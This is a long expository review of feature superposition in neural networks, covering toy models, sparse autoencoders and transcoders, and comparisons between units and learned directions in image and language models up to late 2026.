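ReLU leaves no negative activations, and two directions without negative entries can be nearly perpendicular only if they mostly use different units. Even so, a layer can have far more features than units. If each feature uses four units equally, and no two features share more than one unit, the cosine between any two is either 0 or 0.25. A layer of 256 units can fit 5,440 such features, with each unit taking part in 85 of them.

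Small overlaps can still add up to large errors. Suppose a network reads one feature by projecting onto its direction while k others are present at strength 1. With random directions in 256 dimensions, the others typically change the reading by about √k/16. If each of the 1,189 features is present 1% of the time, about 12 are present at once, and the error is typically around 0.2, which is small compared with a feature at strength 1. If each is present half the time, the error is around 1.5, and the reading is useless. The argument therefore works only if features are sparse. This is a reasonable assumption for many visual features, since most positions in most photographs don't contain, for example, a dog's head.

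ReLU can then remove much of what remains. If absent features typically read 0.2, subtracting 0.3 before applying ReLU sets most of them to zero. A feature that is present falls from 1 to 0.7, which the next layer can correct with larger weights.

### The toy model

Elhage and colleagues tested whether training would actually find such arrangements. Their toy model takes the strengths of n features, compresses them into a smaller number of dimensions and tries to rebuild them:

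output = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The list x holds the feature strengths, and W is a matrix whose columns are the features' directions. Multiplying x by W gives the compressed activation. Multiplying that by Wᵀ projects it onto each feature's direction, and b adds a constant to each result. The entry for features i and j in WᵀW is the dot product of their directions, so it measures how much one feature affects the other's recovered strength.

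The smallest interesting case in a plane has three features at 120 degrees to one another, with b set to zero. Their directions are (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), and every pair has a dot product of −0.5. The results depend on how many features are present:

| Features present | x | Before ReLU | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | (1, 0, 0) | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) |
| Two | (1, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
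| Three | (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

With one feature present, ReLU removes the leakage and the output is exactly right. With two, both features come out at half their true strength. With three, the features cancel out, and the output is the same as for an empty input.

If each feature is present 1% of the time, independently of the others, two or more coincide in about 0.03% of inputs. Most inputs are empty, so this is about 1% of the inputs that contain any feature. The triangle gets these inputs wrong. The alternative, giving two features a dimension each and ignoring the third, causes an error whenever the third appears. Its average squared error is 0.01, compared with 0.00015 for the triangle. If each feature is present half the time, two or more coincide in half of all inputs, and the triangle does slightly worse than ignoring a feature (0.56 compared with 0.50).

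The error with two features comes from how the network reads the activation. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this by assigning red, green and blue to the three directions. If every colour contains at most two of them, no two colours share a point in the plane, so a better decoder could recover both strengths. Once colours can contain all three, different colours can share a point, as dark red (1/3, 0, 0) and salmon pink (1, 2/3, 2/3) do, and no decoder can tell them apart.

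Ivanitskiy and colleagues also proved how many features this kind of ReLU readout can handle at once, assuming that each feature is either on or off and the readout only has to identify which are on. For suitable sets of directions in d dimensions, the readout is always right when up to about √d features are on, and it is right with high probability for random combinations of up to about d/log n, where n is the total number of features. With 256 units and 1,189 features, these limits are 16 and 36, leaving out the constants. So the argument doesn't depend on a special arrangement in a plane.

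### What the toy networks learned

In training, Elhage and colleagues multiplied the squared error in reconstructing each feature by an importance they had assigned to it. They also varied the features' sparsity, or how often each was absent. When present, a feature took a random strength between 0 and 1.

With five features and two dimensions, the result depended on sparsity:

- When all the features were always present, the network gave the two most important a dimension each and ignored the rest.
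- When each was present 20% of the time, it stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions.
- When each was present 10% of the time, it stored all five as a pentagon.

Unlike in the triangle, neighbouring directions in the pentagon have a positive dot product, so each feature leaks into its neighbours' readings. *Math for AI safety* (2026) gives an example in which two neighbouring features are present at strength 1, and projecting onto either direction gives 1.31. ReLU alone can't remove positive leakage, so the trained networks learned a slightly negative b and longer directions to compensate.

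Without ReLU, the model never stored more features than it had dimensions, because any overlap, positive or negative, adds error that always outweighs the benefit of an extra feature. With ReLU, negative overlap adds no error when only one feature is present.

In networks with 20 features and five dimensions, superposition began with the less important features. The most important ones kept their own dimensions until all the features became rarer.

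The change from one arrangement to another is abrupt. The simplest example has two features and one dimension, where the network can store one feature and ignore the other or give them opposite directions. Suppose each feature is simply on or off and is present with probability p. Errors on the second feature count r times as much as errors on the first, where r is at most 1, and b is zero. Ignoring the second feature costs rp on average. Using opposite directions costs (1 + r)p², because the features cancel out when both are present. Sharing is therefore better when

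p < r/(1 + r)

That means below 50% if the features are equally important, and below about 9% if the second is a tenth as important. At each threshold, the best direction for the second feature jumps from zero to full length. Elhage and colleagues found a similar jump in trained networks with varying feature strengths.

Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI independently reproduced several of these results. The Redwood group found that the boundaries between arrangements looked quite different with other activation functions. Tom McGrath at DeepMind solved a simplified version exactly and found another arrangement, in which two common and important features point in almost the same direction. These results make it more certain that superposition occurs in small networks, but show that the boundaries can't be applied to a network like AlexNet.

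The basic toy model is also a limited guide to image networks because its compressed layer has no ReLU, and so no privileged basis. Elhage and colleagues therefore trained a second kind of network, with ReLU in the hidden layer, to compute the absolute values of 100 features using 40 units. Computing an absolute value exactly takes two units, one for positive values and one for negative ones, so 40 units can do this for only 20 features.

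When all the features were always present, each unit represented one feature. As the features became rarer, some units began to represent several, and when each feature was present 0.1% of the time, all the units were heavily mixed. At frequencies in between, the same layer contained both single-feature and mixed units. Many mixed units had a large weight for one feature and smaller weights for others, so the images that activated them most would nearly always show the main feature, and a researcher who looked only at those images would miss the others.

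### Mixed units without superposition

Superposition forces some units to be polysemantic, but so does a mere rotation, as in the 45-degree example earlier.

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, therefore define superposition without mentioning units. A set of features is in superposition if every feature's direction overlaps with another's and some decoder can recover all the features' strengths to a chosen accuracy. A rotated code fails this test because its directions don't overlap, and overlapping directions fail it if no decoder can recover the strengths that accurately. To show that a layer holds more features than dimensions, a researcher also has to count the recoverable features.

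Training can also produce mixed units by accident. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes experiments by Lecomte and colleagues with networks that had enough units for every feature. Random starting weights can make one unit the best early detector of two features. If training also penalises activity spread over many units, both features may stay there, even though other units are free. A list of what each unit responds to doesn't show whether units are mixed for this reason or because the layer had fewer units than features.

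### What superposition predicts

If an image network stores features in superposition, researchers should find:

1. Units that respond to several unrelated things.
2. Special directions that are easier to interpret than both units and random directions.
3. More of these special directions than there are units.

Mixed units are weak evidence for superposition, because rotation and accidents of training would also produce them. Finding special directions that match concepts better than single units do would show that units aren't the right pieces to study, but a rotated code has such directions without any superposition.

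Superposition differs from a rotation only in having more special directions than units, and this surplus is the hardest prediction to establish. A method set to return 10,000 directions will return 10,000, whether or not the network uses that many. The directions must also belong to features that can vary separately. In the layer with 16 coloured shapes, "red" doesn't count as a seventeenth feature, because its strength is the sum of the four red units. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, began testing these predictions in a language model using sparse autoencoders. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still describes superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

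Elhage and colleagues also checked their model against earlier findings about real networks. In GoogLeNet, the share of polysemantic units rises in later layers. The toy model would predict this if later layers detect rarer things, such as floppy ears rather than edges. But later features may also be harder to name, so more units might look polysemantic to a person even if each had a single meaning.

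Elhage and colleagues also found a possible link to adversarial examples, which are inputs with small, deliberate changes that make a network give wrong answers. If directions overlap, an attacker can change the reading of one feature by slightly adjusting many others. In the toy networks, vulnerability to such attacks more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. But adversarial examples have other plausible explanations, and the researchers hesitated to say how much superposition contributes in practice.

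### Related features and shared directions

The argument so far treats overlap between features as harmful, which makes sense if features occur independently. But photographs with beds are more likely to contain pillows. In simple cases of such correlations, Elhage and colleagues found that networks tended to keep features that occur together at right angles, put them side by side if there wasn't room, and merged them if there was very little room.

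Prieto and colleagues studied more realistic correlations by training the same kind of ReLU model on words. Each input recorded which of the 10,000 most frequent words, excluding very common ones such as prepositions, appeared in a Wikipedia passage. They found that overlap could improve the reconstruction. For example, "Christmas" is more likely to appear in a passage that contains "December", so some leakage from one to the other helps.

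With 200 dimensions, related words formed clear clusters. The clusters weakened with 800 dimensions, but returned when training penalised large weights. The networks also arranged the months in a circle. Researchers have seen both patterns in language models, and the standard account of superposition, in which features spread out to reduce interference, doesn't explain them.

These results weaken the premise that feature directions have to be nearly perpendicular. They also suggest a second reason, besides the choice of training images, why Net2Vec's vectors for "dog" and "cat" were so similar: a network might benefit from storing the two concepts in similar directions.

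Features arranged in a circle are harder to count. Twelve months arranged around a circle in a plane could be twelve features in superposition, or one two-dimensional feature in which the position around the circle gives the time of year. In the second case, there are no more features than dimensions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports other exceptions to the idea that each feature is a single direction, including quantities that vary along curves. It's unclear how common these exceptions are, partly because there has been comparatively little research on nonlinear features, as *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (2024) notes.

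### When the strength of a feature changes its meaning

Lengthening an activation without changing its direction can change its meaning, which shouldn't happen if direction gives a feature's identity and length gives its strength. In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022), Black, Sharkey and colleagues scaled up the activations for a photograph of a cougar in one layer of an image network, and the network classified the photograph as a cheetah. In a ReLU network, stronger inputs can switch later units on or off, which can change what the later layers compute.

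Black and colleagues proposed studying regions of activation space, which they call polytopes, instead of directions. Within a region, the same later units are on, so the rest of the network acts like a single weighted sum and a direction keeps its meaning. But a real network has an enormous number of regions, and they accept that directions are much easier to reason about. They also note that the wrong answers were often related to the right ones, as a cheetah is to a cougar.

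We should expect some of these failures if the network uses superposition. In the pentagon, one feature at strength 1 leaks 0.31 into each neighbour, and a bias of −0.31 removes the leakage. At strength 2 the leakage is 0.62 and the bias removes only half of it, so two features that are absent from the input appear in the output. Given the scaling results, the premise that features are directions should therefore be limited to the range of strengths the network normally encounters, not rejected.

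Storing features is also easier than computing with them. The toy model only has to reproduce its input, whereas the layers of an image network have to turn edges into wheels and wheels into cars. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a layer can store exponentially many on-off features if few are present at once, but for certain families of tasks, a network with m units per layer can compute at most about m²/log m new features. This limit is still well above the number of units, but far below what the number of nearly perpendicular directions would suggest.

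## Finding directions by sparse dictionary learning and comparing them with units

If a layer stores features in superposition, it should contain more feature directions than units, and those directions should be easier to interpret than the units. Concept vectors can't test this well, because each one needs labelled examples. Sparse dictionary learning needs no labels and looks for all of a layer's directions at once. Since 2023, researchers have mostly done this with sparse autoencoders in language models. The first comparisons found the learned directions much easier to interpret than units. Later comparisons found a much smaller gap, partly because some earlier work measured units at a point in the network where nothing favours them over other directions.

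### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder takes another network's activation x, converts it into a longer list of strengths c, and rebuilds x from that list. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used this version:

c = ReLU(Mx + b)

x̂ = Mᵀc

Each row of M is a learned direction of length 1. The first step, the encoder, projects x onto every direction, adds a constant and replaces negative results with zero. The second step, the decoder, multiplies each direction by its strength and adds up the results. The researcher decides how many directions there are, usually several times the number of dimensions. Training then looks for the M and b that minimise

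loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + α(c₁ + c₂ + … + cₘ)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalises the total strength, which pushes most strengths to zero, and α sets the balance between the two. The directions need a fixed length because training could otherwise reduce the penalty just by making the directions longer and the strengths smaller.

When there are more directions than dimensions, many different lists of strengths produce the same activation, and the penalty selects the one with the smallest total. The toy model's three directions at 120 degrees add up to zero, so the activation (1, 0) could be the first direction at strength 1, or all three at strengths 2, 1 and 1. Both rebuild the activation exactly, but their total strengths are 1 and 4, so the penalty is lower for the first.

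Bricken and colleagues tried several older and more powerful dictionary learning methods before settling on autoencoders. They worried that a more powerful method might recover features that the network can't access. In the triangle, for example, minimizing total strength would recover two features exactly, whereas the toy model's ReLU step halves them. An autoencoder's encoder resembles an ordinary layer of the network, so it should separate features about as well as the network does.

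They had also tried to avoid the problem by training networks without superposition, even allowing only one unit to be active at a time, but the units still had mixed meanings. Suppose four features never occur together, are equally common, and each predicts a different next word, and the network has a single on-off unit. If the unit responds only to the first feature, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it responds to the first two, the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favors the mixed unit. This is another cause of polysemantic units, besides rotation and accidents of training.

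A sparse autoencoder is trained without labels, so people have to work out afterwards what each of its thousands of directions means. They usually start by looking at the inputs that activate a direction, which can easily mislead them, as the top-image test showed.

### Scores for learned directions in language models

Cunningham and colleagues automated this step, following a method that OpenAI researchers had introduced for units:

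1. A language model reads texts that activate a direction and writes a description of what they have in common.
2. The model uses the description to predict how strongly the direction responds to other texts.
3. The correlation between the predicted and actual activations is the direction's score.

Their main comparison used the residual stream of Pythia-70M, a small language model. The residual stream is a running total, here 512 numbers, that each layer reads and adds to. They trained autoencoders with twice as many directions as the stream has dimensions and scored 150 directions from each. They did the same for the stream's own coordinates, random directions, principal components (perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most) and independent components (directions whose readings are as statistically independent as possible).

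The learned directions scored far higher than all of these in the early layers. By layer 4, independent components scored about as well, and in the final layer the learned directions had hardly any advantage. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the automatic descriptions may partly explain this, because later features are often easier to explain by their effect on the output, which the describing model wasn't given.

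Independent component analysis normally finds no more directions than the space has dimensions. Its good result at layer 4 therefore suggests that, at least in that layer, finding interpretable directions didn't require more directions than dimensions.

The scores were also modest in absolute terms. The first five directions in the layer 1 dictionary, which are in arbitrary order, scored 0.57, 0.55, 0.33, 0.19 and −0.11. The highest-scoring one responded to the number 5 and, more weakly, to personal names. Its correlation of 0.57 accounts for about a third of the variation in its activation.

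The fact that learned directions outperform the residual stream's coordinates is weak evidence that they would outperform units like AlexNet's. The residual stream has no ReLU or similar function acting on each coordinate, and Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that there is little reason to expect features to line up with its axes. Its coordinates are probably more like a second set of random directions than like the units of conv5.

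Their interventions are better evidence that the learned directions affect the network's predictions. They gave a larger Pythia model sentences that required it to predict who was receiving something, then replaced its activations along some of the learned directions with those from a sentence naming a different person. The model's predictions approached those for the other sentence after fewer replacements than with principal components. Autoencoders trained without the sparsity penalty had no such advantage over principal components.

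### From 512 units to 4,096 directions

Bricken and colleagues made a fairer comparison with units. They studied the 512 units in the MLP of a one-layer language model. The MLP is the part of a transformer layer that applies ReLU to each unit, so its units had a privileged basis. The team trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 directions on 8 billion of the MLP's activations, and focused on a dictionary of 4,096 directions, or eight per unit.

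One of these directions responds to Arabic script. Arabic text makes up 0.13% of the training data but 81% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) that activate the direction. That share rises from 25% where the direction is barely active to 98% at activations above 5. Removing the direction made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. These results are stronger evidence than a row of top-activating examples because they cover weak activations and test how the direction affects the model's predictions.

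No single unit picked out Arabic script as the direction did. Bricken and colleagues looked at each unit's top 20 examples and found Arabic script in only one example, for one unit. The direction has weights of at least 0.1 on 27 units, and the unit that correlates best with it responds to a mixture of non-English languages. A second model, trained on the same data from different random weights, had a direction whose activations correlated at 0.91 with those of the first model's direction.

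The researchers chose this example and three others partly because simple rules can identify the relevant text, so the examples show that such directions exist but not how typical they are. The Arabic direction also misses some Arabic text, such as the prefix that means "the", which another learned direction responds to instead.

A dictionary can contain more directions than the layer has features. The layer described earlier represents 16 coloured shapes with four colour units and four shape units. A red square activates two units at strength 1, for a total strength of 2. If an autoencoder gives "red square" its own direction, halfway between the two units, that direction needs a strength of only 1.41. The penalty on total strength therefore favours 16 directions for a layer that stores eight features in eight units. An analyst who counted each direction as a feature would wrongly conclude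 that the layer was in superposition.

### The return to image networks

Klindt and colleagues compared units with learned directions in an early layer of a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. Their best method, which was simpler than a sparse autoencoder, sorted the activations of many images into K clusters and used the centre of each cluster as a direction.

The cluster directions scored higher than the layer's 256 units, principal components, independent components and a sparse autoencoder on an automated measure of how similar a direction's top five images are. They averaged −0.0159, compared with −0.0188 for the best autoencoder, on an arbitrary scale where higher is better. The analysis covered only an early layer because the measure agreed best with human judgements there, though the agreement was only moderate, at 0.71 on a scale where 0.5 is chance.

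The measure may favour clustering, because a method that groups similar activations is likely to find directions whose top images resemble each other. The other test, in which a program predicts which of two images activates a direction more, is more convincing. The program did better for cluster directions than for units, including on pairs with less extreme activations. The advantage was largest when the program compared images by colour and smaller when it compared them by category.

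Klindt and colleagues presented this as evidence consistent with superposition. But 128, 256 and 512 clusters all gave similar scores, so the better directions didn't have to outnumber the units. The result supports the claim that some directions off the unit axes are easier to interpret than units in this layer. That would also be true if the layer's features had only been rotated.

Principal components did worse than the best learned directions both here and in Pythia, and superposition would explain why. Principal components are always at right angles, so they can't match features that aren't. If two equally common features of equal strength have the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the principal components are (0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, −0.89), which are the features' sum and difference scaled to length 1, and neither matches a feature. There also can't be more principal components than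 units. A poor score for principal components therefore doesn't show that a layer lacks meaningful directions.

Sparse autoencoders have since become a common tool for larger image networks. For example, Gu and colleagues' test of top images used directions from autoencoders. The test didn't include units, so it doesn't show whether directions or units are easier to interpret.

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) challenges the need for learned directions in image networks. It argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the mixed units in GoogLeNet, also known as InceptionV1. Cammarata had co-written *Zoom In*, the essay that introduced many researchers to superposition. He trained new versions of the network, keeping its size and training data but adding later design changes meant to help deep layers learn. He judged 99% to 100% of the units in the new version's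 last layer easily interpretable, whereas he and his colleagues had found almost no interpretable units in that layer of the original.

He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Units in the smaller ones covered broader concepts rather than mixtures of unrelated ones. For example, a smaller network had one unit for many kinds of car where a larger network had several. This is relevant to the premise that a network needs more features than it has units, because a network with too few units can also represent fewer, coarser features.

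Cammarata also disputes the car circuit. He and his co-authors had thought that a combination of dog units stored the car feature, but he now reports that no later unit takes that combination as input. He also says he knows of no other published circuit of the right kind. If he is right, the best-known example of superposition in an image network does not show superposition.

He calls the essay a working hypothesis, and his percentages depend on what he counts as interpretable. The new versions also can't establish what the original network does, so he retrained the original design, which still produced messy late layers, and followed its least interpretable units as they developed. He concluded that they were growing into neighbouring concepts rather than arbitrary ones.

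### Similar scores for untrained networks

An automated score is useful only if it is lower for networks that have learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained sparse autoencoders on each trained model and on several copies with random weights. As a control, they replaced each word's usual input to the trained model with fresh random noise, so a repeated word got a different input each time.

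Their main score came from fuzzing, a test in which a language model describes a direction and then judges whether words marked in sample texts activate it. They tested 100 directions from each autoencoder. The trained and random versions of the largest model had overlapping scores, while the noise control scored near chance. Several measures of how well the autoencoders rebuilt the activations were also similar.

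A network with random weights still gives different words different activations, so an autoencoder can find a direction that responds only to a single word, such as "river". A description of that direction will predict its activations very well. Heap and colleagues measured how many different tokens activated each direction. In random models, directions tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every layer. In trained models, they responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, as we'd expect if they were detecting something more abstract.

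So the autoencoders found different things in trained networks than in random ones, but the usual scores did not reflect the difference. The problem also isn't universal. The gap between trained and random models was wider in the smallest Pythia models, and Heap and colleagues note that in Bricken and colleagues' work, the random control scored clearly worse than the trained one-layer model. Heap and colleagues also cite work on chess-playing models in which autoencoders extracted far more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones.

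Together with Korznikov and colleagues' finding that partly frozen autoencoders score almost as well as fully trained ones, this makes a high average score weak evidence that a dictionary has recovered what a network learned. It casts less doubt on individual cases such as the Arabic direction, where researchers also checked weak activations, the effect of removing the direction, and a second model.

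### Probes and reconstruction errors

Some researchers instead judged dictionaries by how useful they were, for example in detecting a known concept. A probe (a classifier trained on labelled activations) can also do this. According to Shabalin and Piotrowski, Kantamneni and colleagues found in 2025 that sparse autoencoders did not beat ordinary logistic regression on 113 classification tasks.

This is a serious objection to using autoencoders as detectors when labels are available. It is less relevant to the original purpose of finding features without labels.

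Reconstruction errors are harder to dismiss. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that when a language model has to use an autoencoder's reconstruction in place of the real residual stream at one layer, it usually predicts text only as well as a model trained with less than a tenth or even a hundredth as much computation. He thought many papers hid this by reporting the change in prediction loss on an ordinary scale. A rise from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than a rise from 4.5 to 5.0, because the last improvements in loss require by far the most training.

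Leo Gao, another interpretability researcher, mostly agreed. Neel Nanda, who leads related work at Google DeepMind, replied that it is difficult to convert a loss into an equivalent amount of computation, and that nobody really knew how to evaluate autoencoders. The estimate is rough, but it means a dictionary can contain many readable directions and still omit much of what the network relies on.

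### Circuits made of units

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) returned to units in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, asking how many units a model needs for a particular task rather than how readable each unit is. A small set of components that is enough for a task is called a circuit. Researchers had generally believed that circuits of units would be much larger than circuits of learned directions.

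The task was to choose a verb that agrees with its subject, such as "are" after "the parents". The researchers ranked the units of Llama 3.1 8B, a model with about 459,000 MLP units, by their estimated effect on the choice. They kept the top-ranked ones and fixed the others at their average activation. Then they calculated

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(model) − m(nothing))

where m is how strongly the model prefers the right verb form to the wrong one, and "nothing" means that every unit is at its average. If the preference is 4 in the full model, 3.8 with the circuit alone and 0 with nothing, the faithfulness is 0.95. They also checked the reverse, that the model lost its preference when they removed only the circuit.

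About 200 units were enough for almost perfect results on both tests, roughly the same as the number of sparse-autoencoder directions needed. Two changes accounted for the difference from earlier work. First, earlier comparisons had used the MLP's outputs, which are weighted sums of its units' activations. Arora, Wu and colleagues used the activations themselves and needed about 100 times fewer components. Second, they estimated each unit's effect more accurately.

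We would expect the first change from the rotation test, because the weighted sums mix the units and have no privileged basis. Comparing learned directions with MLP outputs is therefore almost as weak a test as comparing them with residual-stream coordinates.

They also traced how the model names the capital of the state containing Dallas. The circuit had 257 units, and they picked out 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions, which fell into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Turning down the "Texas" group made the model name capitals of other states. In most of 50 such questions, changing the activation of one "say a capital" unit switched the model's top answer from the capital to the state.

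A small circuit doesn't show that each unit has one meaning, because a unit essential to verb agreement could also respond to something unrelated in other texts. The researchers also chose the 23 units in the Dallas circuit because the units' descriptions made sense. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many units for a person to interpret easily.

### Learned directions that are really units

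If units are often meaningful, a good dictionary should recover them. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested this in 13 published transcoders, which are dictionaries that imitate a layer's computation. They called a learned direction a "neuron feature" if both the pattern it reads and the vector it writes closely matched those of a single unit.

Such directions were a minority of each dictionary, but they were active much more often than the others. In late layers of the Gemma 3 models, they accounted for 58% of all activity in the smallest model and 83% in the largest. Early layers had few of them.

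The researchers argued that the neuron features may be the only stable part of what a transcoder learns, since the rest changes from one training run to another. Their own counts support a weaker conclusion. These are for one layer of Gemma 3 4B:

| Directions in the dictionary | Found again in another run | Of those, matching a unit |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,100 |
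| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 |

In the smallest dictionary, 78% of the recurring directions matched a unit, but fewer than half did in the largest, which left about 11,500 recurring directions with no matching unit. Superposition predicts such directions and a purely local code does not, though they could also be narrower versions of features that have their own units, or combinations such as "red square".

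Shabalin and Piotrowski also found that units were about as easy to interpret as transcoder directions when judged by their strongest activations, but noticeably harder when judged over the full range of activations. A study that considers only strong activations will therefore favor units. The same gap between top examples and the rest made the 2013 comparison hard to interpret.

However, strong activations may matter more for the model's predictions. When the researchers kept only the strongest units and added a trained linear correction, the predictions stayed closer to the original than with a transcoder, even though the transcoder reproduced the layer's output more accurately. Some of what a transcoder learns apparently improves the reconstruction without affecting the predictions.

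### Where the comparison stood in late 2026

The reported readability of units in language models has changed greatly in three years. Cammarata recalls that in Bricken and colleagues' 2023 study, the median unit scored 0 out of 14, meaning that the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. For Qwen3-32B, a recent model, he estimates that about 90% of units have one main function and another 7% have two related functions, counting a unit's positive and negative activations separately. He warns that these figures depend on the chosen thresholds, especially for weak activations.

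The models, the tools and the standard of judgement all changed at once, so it is hard to say how much clearer the units themselves have become. Modern models also have far more units, and most use gated MLPs, in which a unit's activation is the product of two signals. Arora, Wu and colleagues suggest that this design may let a model hold more features without making its activity less sparse.

A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports more measurements from another Qwen model. Removing the weakest 92.2% of unit activations raised the model's prediction loss by 2.9%. Given a written description of a unit, an AI judge was 95% accurate at distinguishing passages that activate the unit from random text. This test is fairly easy, since a description of "Colorado" rules out most random text. Tigges and colleagues also used the descriptions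 to simulate units word by word when the units were strongly active, which reversed 73% of the recoverable damage from removing them.

The 2.9% is smaller than one might expect, but as Bushnaq argued about autoencoders, a small rise in the loss of a highly trained model can be equivalent to a large reduction in training. Tigges and colleagues accept that some units are genuinely polysemantic.

Whether a unit counts as polysemantic also depends on whether we judge it by what activates it or by how it affects the model's output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a unit in Llama 3.1 8B that responds to questions about a password-cracking tool and about the author of a Gospel. The topics are unrelated, but the tool is called John the Ripper, and in both cases the unit makes the model more likely to write "John". In the cases they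 sampled, units added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

This suggests that earlier studies could have overstated how mixed units are by missing common elements in the output, as well as visual patterns such as vertical rails. A row of top examples wouldn't show the common element in the "John" unit, because it is in the output.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap found that selected units usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but changed a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. According to the forum post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), we don't know whether Goodfire's findings apply to the leading companies' models, whose designs aren't public.

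Good evidence for units is compatible with good evidence for some off-axis directions, because a layer might give its most common or important features their own units and spread rarer ones over several. Elhage and colleagues' toy networks did this at intermediate levels of sparsity. Evidence from language models is fairly consistent with this explanation, since transcoder directions that match units are active more than ten times as often as the others. But it is also consistent with the rarer directions being mostly products of the dictionary's training.

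The laboratories that did most to develop dictionary learning have turned to other priorities. Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results for sparse autoencoders on practical tasks, then announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it was moving from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure progress directly.

Anthropic's team made a similar change a year later. Its long-term aim had been to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team now concentrates on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. He says it changed focus because models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, and because the company needs to investigate cases when models misbehave. A complete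 account of a model's mechanisms has also proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text is proving tractable.

One such translation method doesn't use a dictionary of directions. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. Like a sparse autoencoder, the system learns from reconstruction error and needs no labels, but its descriptions don't have to assign a separate direction to each feature. The training doesn't force the descriptions to be faithful, so the researchers checked their main findings with other methods.

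Sparse autoencoders remain in use. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) called them a valuable tool and presented a new variant that averages over a turn of conversation.
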